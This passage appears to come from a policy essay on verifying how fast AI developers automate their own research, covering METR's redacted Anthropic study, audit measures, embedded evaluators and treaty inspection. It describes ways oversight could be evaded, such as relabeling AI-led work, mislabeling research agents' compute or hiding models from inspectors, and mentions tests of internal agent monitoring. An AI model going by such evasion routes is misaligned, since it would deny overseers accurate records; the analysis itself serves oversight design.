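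METR also looked for bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of chips for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information. An inspector with slightly less access could have reached a different conclusion without realizing that information was missing.

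### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

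This is a good argument for hiding a training method. It also applies to more than methods, because a rival can learn where to spend its money just from hearing that a certain bottleneck has disappeared. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and a reader couldn't tell the difference. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had commercial reasons to care how the report read.

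METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal on such an important question. Publishing everything would not have settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A fairly cheap improvement would be to have a second team read the same material under the same confidentiality and reach its own estimate. thezvi would have Congress subpoena the full report, a suggestion credited to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

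The published number has its own weaknesses. Anthropic's index has the usual bias towards work that is easy to mark, and AI may have done much less to speed up progress on messier work. METR also gives reasons to think Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive by comparison. However, some growth rates seemed to have risen further very recently, and the index had at times understated improvements in practical usefulness.

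### Measuring the research instead of the model

When a developer automates its research, its staff will start to work differently before the results appear in a finished model. METR recommended in 2025 that the US government measure how far leading developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI. Companies have since published several such measures, and an auditor could confirm some of them much more easily than others.

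| Measure | Reported figure | What an auditor could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–24 level in spring 2026 | The count, from the company's code records |
| Speed-up a model achieves on a fixed piece of training code | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | The result, by running the test again |
| Share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | A sample of the classifications, if the rules are clear |
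| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete | 46% in October 2026 | Whether the agent finished; less so how long a person would have needed |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Only that staff gave these answers |
| Computing power used by AI research agents | METR saw Anthropic's spending over time | The total, from scheduling and billing records |

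The code count is one of the hardest measures to interpret, though it is the easiest to audit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold increase in output almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if each line is as good and as concise as the old ones and researchers divide their effort as standard economic models assume. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the first assumption, since an AI that writes three lines where an engineer wrote one would triple the count without achieving anything extra.

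The speed test that Tom's Hardware describes is better in one respect, which is that an auditor could repeat it and get a similar answer, because each new model has to make the same program run faster. But it covers only one kind of task, and a developer could train a model specifically for that task.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to what governments want to know. It sorts research work into levels by how much of it Claude does, and 26% was at the level where Claude leads. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. An auditor could check the index by reclassifying a hundred projects from their records, but "leads" is ambiguous. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and that fully autonomous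 contributions were still a minor factor. That can be consistent with the 26% figure if Claude counts as leading a project that a person chooses, corrects and approves.

A limit on such work would be easy to evade. If a government allowed AI to lead at most 30% of a company's research, the company could move a project down a level by having an employee click "approve" at each stage. OpenAI's completion rate has a similar problem, because the company chooses which tasks to hand over. If it gave agents harder tasks, the rate would fall even as the agents took over more of the research.

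Compute allocation looks like the best candidate for an audit. The software that assigns chips to jobs records who used them and for how long, and an auditor could check the total against the number of chips and the electricity bill. A developer can't easily hide the hours, but it can mislabel a research agent as customer service, so the auditor could also inspect a random sample of jobs in each category. California would need roughly this kind of audit for its proposed cap on recursive self-improvement. The audit still would not measure how good the research was, and a better agent would get more done with the same allocation.

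### Evaluators who stay

METR's study was a single project on one subject, done at Anthropic's invitation. Other recent examinations were shorter. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI later that year and found several new weaknesses. A developer that finishes three models between July and October can easily train one between such visits.

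Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who would still be there when a training run ends. McCandlish says that METR's study began well before this commitment and is separate from it, but that the study illustrates well why evaluators are useful, since they get a clearer picture when they have more access.

How much such evaluators could achieve depends on terms that the METR study leaves open. Anthropic chose METR, decided what was too sensitive to share and controlled what the public could read. Evaluators who may be asked to leave after an unwelcome finding have a reason to soften their criticism. A law could fix this by letting a public body appoint them and giving them a right to report to the government without the company's redactions. The company could still redact the public version.

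Outside auditors are due sooner, by the December 31 deadline in the White House Accord, but their job is to audit model safety and they may not look at the pace of research. The six companies also hire their own auditors, as they do for their accounts. Unlike financial auditors, who can compare a company's books with statements from its bank, AI auditors have few records from third parties. The closest equivalents are probably electricity bills and invoices for rented chips, which confirm how much computing took place but not what it produced.

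Evaluators would become attractive to spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An inspectorate that held research records from every leading developer would be a much more valuable target than a nonprofit with one company's data.

### A pause that outsiders can't see

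The obvious criticism of the six-week delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced in November is that nobody outside the company can check it. Anthropic has not said publicly when the run would otherwise have started, so outsiders cannot distinguish the delay from an ordinary schedule. Satellite images would not reveal it, because the chips would stay busy serving customers, running experiments and doing reinforcement learning on existing models. The next public release may come months later and would show little about when pretraining began.

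Even a genuine pause might slow progress very little. Researchers could use the six weeks to test improvements to the training method and then start a better run. The announcement concerned pretraining, and most of the work that METR found accelerating continues with or without a large training run.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, since a halt by one company would only change who leads. Embedded evaluators could verify much of such a pause. They could check the chip scheduler to confirm that no job above an agreed size had started, and ask engineers what they were working on. If several competitors paused together, each would want the same evaluators, or at least the same checklist, in every company.

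### Whether a rival state would open the same records

A foreign intelligence service would want the information Anthropic showed METR. A rival that knew about the recent efficiency gains, the staff responsible for them and the scores of unreleased models would know which methods to copy and whom to recruit. McCandlish's reason for keeping the details from the public is an even stronger reason to keep them from a Chinese official, and a Chinese developer would have the same objection to showing such details to an American official.

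Each country could instead let its own evaluators in and exchange only their conclusions. As in METR's report, the other side would receive a growth rate with a wide interval, a few paragraphs of reasoning and a statement that the best evidence had been removed. Americans can decide whether to trust METR based on its earlier work and funding, but a rival government would have to trust evaluators who live under the jurisdiction of the state they are vouching for.

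Giving inspectors access only to test scores seems more promising. METR's figure of 1.9 came from tests, whereas the 80% share attributed to AI required evidence about how the company works. Enforcing a treaty that limited the pace of progress would require the scores but not the cause of the progress. Foreign inspectors could test each unreleased model on a sealed machine that reveals only its results, much as the cable at the Soviet test site measured the explosion without anyone opening the bomb. They would still need to know that they were seeing every model. Model 4 finished training weeks before the public heard of it, and a state that wanted to understate its progress would leave its next model off the list given to inspectors.
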